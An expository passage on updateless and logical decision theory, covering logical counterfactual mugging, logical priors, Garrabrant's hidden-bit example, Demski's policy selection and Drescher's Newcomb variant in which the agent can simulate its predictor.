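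This method doesn't require anyone to find the right lines of code. If T has a short proof that part of the agent's code calculates the digit correctly, then supposing that the digit is even also implies that this code returns an even number. But the method gives no answer for "0 = 1", which has a very short refutation. It would also fail for pi if someone found a way to write short proofs of distant digits, and one commenter asked why that discovery should make the agent lose money. Slepnev's earlier objection also applies, since proof lengths depend on the formal system.

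We could be uncertain about which digit of pi Omega used, rather than suppose that a digit has a different value. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* considers this approach. Omega might have used another digit, and some digits are odd, so the alternatives are all possible. Slepnev objected to a similar suggestion by imagining an agent that cares about only one world, where Omega's program always uses the millionth digit, so there is no other digit to consider.

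### A prior over mathematics

Even if we know what Omega calculates, we still need a reason for the agent to pay after it has proved that the digit is even. Slepnev discusses a problem of Dai's in which the agent can calculate the digit by the time it gets the offer. As Slepnev describes it, the agent has to choose a decision algorithm before it can do the calculation.

In one version, the digit determines whether a paperclip maximizer or a staple maximizer gets to choose. The chooser can make 10^10 of its own product, or defer and let the other machine make 10^20 of the other's product. Before either machine knows the digit, a shared policy of deferring gives each a 50% chance of 10^20 of its own product instead of a 50% chance of 10^10. But once the paperclip maximizer learns that it is the chooser, deferring produces no paperclips.

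Slepnev considers giving an updateless agent a fixed "logical prior", an assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements that it keeps using no matter what it later proves. Such an agent would give way and would pay Omega, even if the digit came to seem as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found this startling but couldn't see how an agent that bets on digits of pi could avoid it without wanting to replace itself later.

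A logical prior is also hard to define. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* considers complete theories that may be inconsistent, and assigns each a quality, which is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint. Consistent theories therefore have quality 1. A statement's quality is the highest quality of any theory containing it. A false statement about pi can then have a quality above 0, but the mugging also requires Omega to evaluate what the agent would do if that statement were true, and the notes report problems with that step.

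### Garrabrant's hidden bit

The second problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is that a logical inductor has no such prior to return to. In Garrabrant's example, the agent again chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, but first it learns a bit. The predictor is much more powerful than the agent but doesn't learn the bit until much later. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

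With a reward of $100, two policies pay as follows:

| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the $5 if the bit is 0, otherwise the $10 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that updates on the bit learns to take the $10 in both cases. If the bit is 0, no reward is available, so the $10 is better. If the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would do if the bit were 0, which it can no longer influence, so the $10 is better again. But before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to taking the $5 if the bit is 0.

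A more powerful predictor fixes the earlier problem with exploration but not this one. Garrabrant also simply assumes that the predictor knows what the agent would do if someone gave it a false value for the bit, so the example doesn't address Dai's question about Omega.

Garrabrant thinks this kind of problem is common. People with no secret may refuse to answer a question so that refusing won't expose them when they do have one. Poker players similarly have to consider what they would have done with other cards.

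A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by using its prior for the bit to choose a policy. Its prior already determines what it would believe after any observation. A logical inductor could only go back to its early market prices. Many of these are bad guesses, so they aren't a careful summary of what was reasonable to believe before the proofs arrived.

### Choosing an early stage

In Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent on day n uses the prices from an earlier day f(n) to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the prices from day n as input and returns an action. The agent can therefore still use its later calculations, but only in the way that its earlier, more ignorant self chose.

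If the market can't compute the digit of pi by day f(n), the agent treats even and odd as about equally likely and learns to choose a policy of paying. The later proof that the digit is even doesn't change the policy, so the agent never has to reason from a contradiction.

The result depends on f. If f grows slowly, the agent will pay even when the digit is fairly easy to calculate, but it also takes longer to learn sensible policies. Demski says the agent must take crazier possibilities seriously to accept the bet for easier digits. He calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. A reader suggested choosing the policy from a still earlier day, f(f(n)), but someone would still have to choose f. The reply was that an agent might give up control to beings that don't exist if it ignores too much of what it knows, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too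 little.

Demski argues more generally that, from outside a decision problem, we can put different agents into it and compare the results. An agent inside the problem can get a similar view by reasoning from an earlier stage, before it knew how things would turn out. Each stage gives a different view of the counterfactuals, and Demski doesn't think any of these views is uniquely correct.

Demski sketches a proof that an agent using this method eventually refuses to cross the troll's bridge, however slowly f grows, because the earlier stage will at some point include the Löbian argument. An earlier proposal, *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, asks whether a solution to Garrabrant's first obstacle would also solve the second. Its substitute for updatelessness relies on a logical counterfactual, so it can't explain what logical counterfactuals are.

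### When the agent can simulate its predictor

An agent can also lose by calculating a fact that seems to depend on the agent itself. *Example decision theory problem* describes a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed in April 2010, based on earlier discussions by Dai and others. The predictor uses a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, rather than a detailed simulation of the agent. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

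The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether the opaque box is full. It then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes, since this pays $1,000 more either way. The predictor can foresee this without a detailed simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have taken only the opaque box and received $1,000,000.

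*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, by LessWrong user orthonormal, gives two formal versions. They use Peano arithmetic and ZFC, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. In both versions, the agent starts with the highest payoff, $1,001,000, and works down, as Slepnev's modal agent does.

In the first version, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a large maximum length. The agent's search ends, so Peano arithmetic can prove what the agent does, and ZFC has a short proof that the predictor will find the right answer. The agent can't run the predictor's search to the end, but it can prove that if it takes one box, the box is full, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

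The second version swaps the theories and the limits, so the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a maximum length and the agent can use every proof in Peano arithmetic. Because the predictor's search now ends, the agent can prove its result in Peano arithmetic by tracing the search. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both pays $1,001,000 and takes both. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both pays $1,000, finds nothing better, and also takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both in either case, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

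In both versions, the predictor proves what the agent outputs. The agent does well only when it can prove that the prediction matches its choice but can't work out the prediction separately.

The second agent loses because Peano arithmetic proves that the box is empty, and the agent keeps that fact when it supposes a different action. By the proof-based definition, the prediction therefore isn't downstream of this agent. Explosion doesn't cause the loss. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take one box, it would also prove that taking one box pays $1,001,000, and the agent would act on that proof by taking one box. So if Peano arithmetic is sound, it is consistent with the supposition that the agent takes one box.

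A commenter pointed out that the agent's theory can't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, so one could argue that taking both boxes is right given what the agent can prove. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box pays nothing.

Policy selection handles Drescher's problem if the agent chooses its policy early enough. The predictor can then work out which policy the agent will choose, while the agent doesn't yet know the prediction. The agent therefore chooses to take one box and keeps to that policy after simulating the predictor. Nesov had similarly suggested that the agent decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor can follow its reasoning.

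### Whether an agent should ignore what it has proved

A commenter on Slepnev's post argued that logical discoveries are different from the observations UDT was designed for. An updateless agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and when it sees a coin land heads, it learns only where it is in that collection. A proof about pi can show that some of the worlds were never possible, which changes the value of every policy. The commenter didn't know how the agent should balance its views before and after the proof, but thought that in this case it probably shouldn't pay.

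Slepnev thought the answer might depend on who is asking. If we are deciding what kind of AI to write, a fixed logical prior is very likely the right approach, because we can write our present ignorance into the program. Dai was asking what decision theory he should follow himself, a question Slepnev considered much harder. A person has no written prior to consult and already knows a lot of mathematics.

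A more modest proposal is an agent that is updateless about observations but accepts whatever it calculates. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in the more common problems that resemble Newcomb's. It refuses to pay Omega once it has calculated the digit. If it expects such offers, it can commit itself to paying, perhaps by building another agent that will pay, but only before it calculates the digit.
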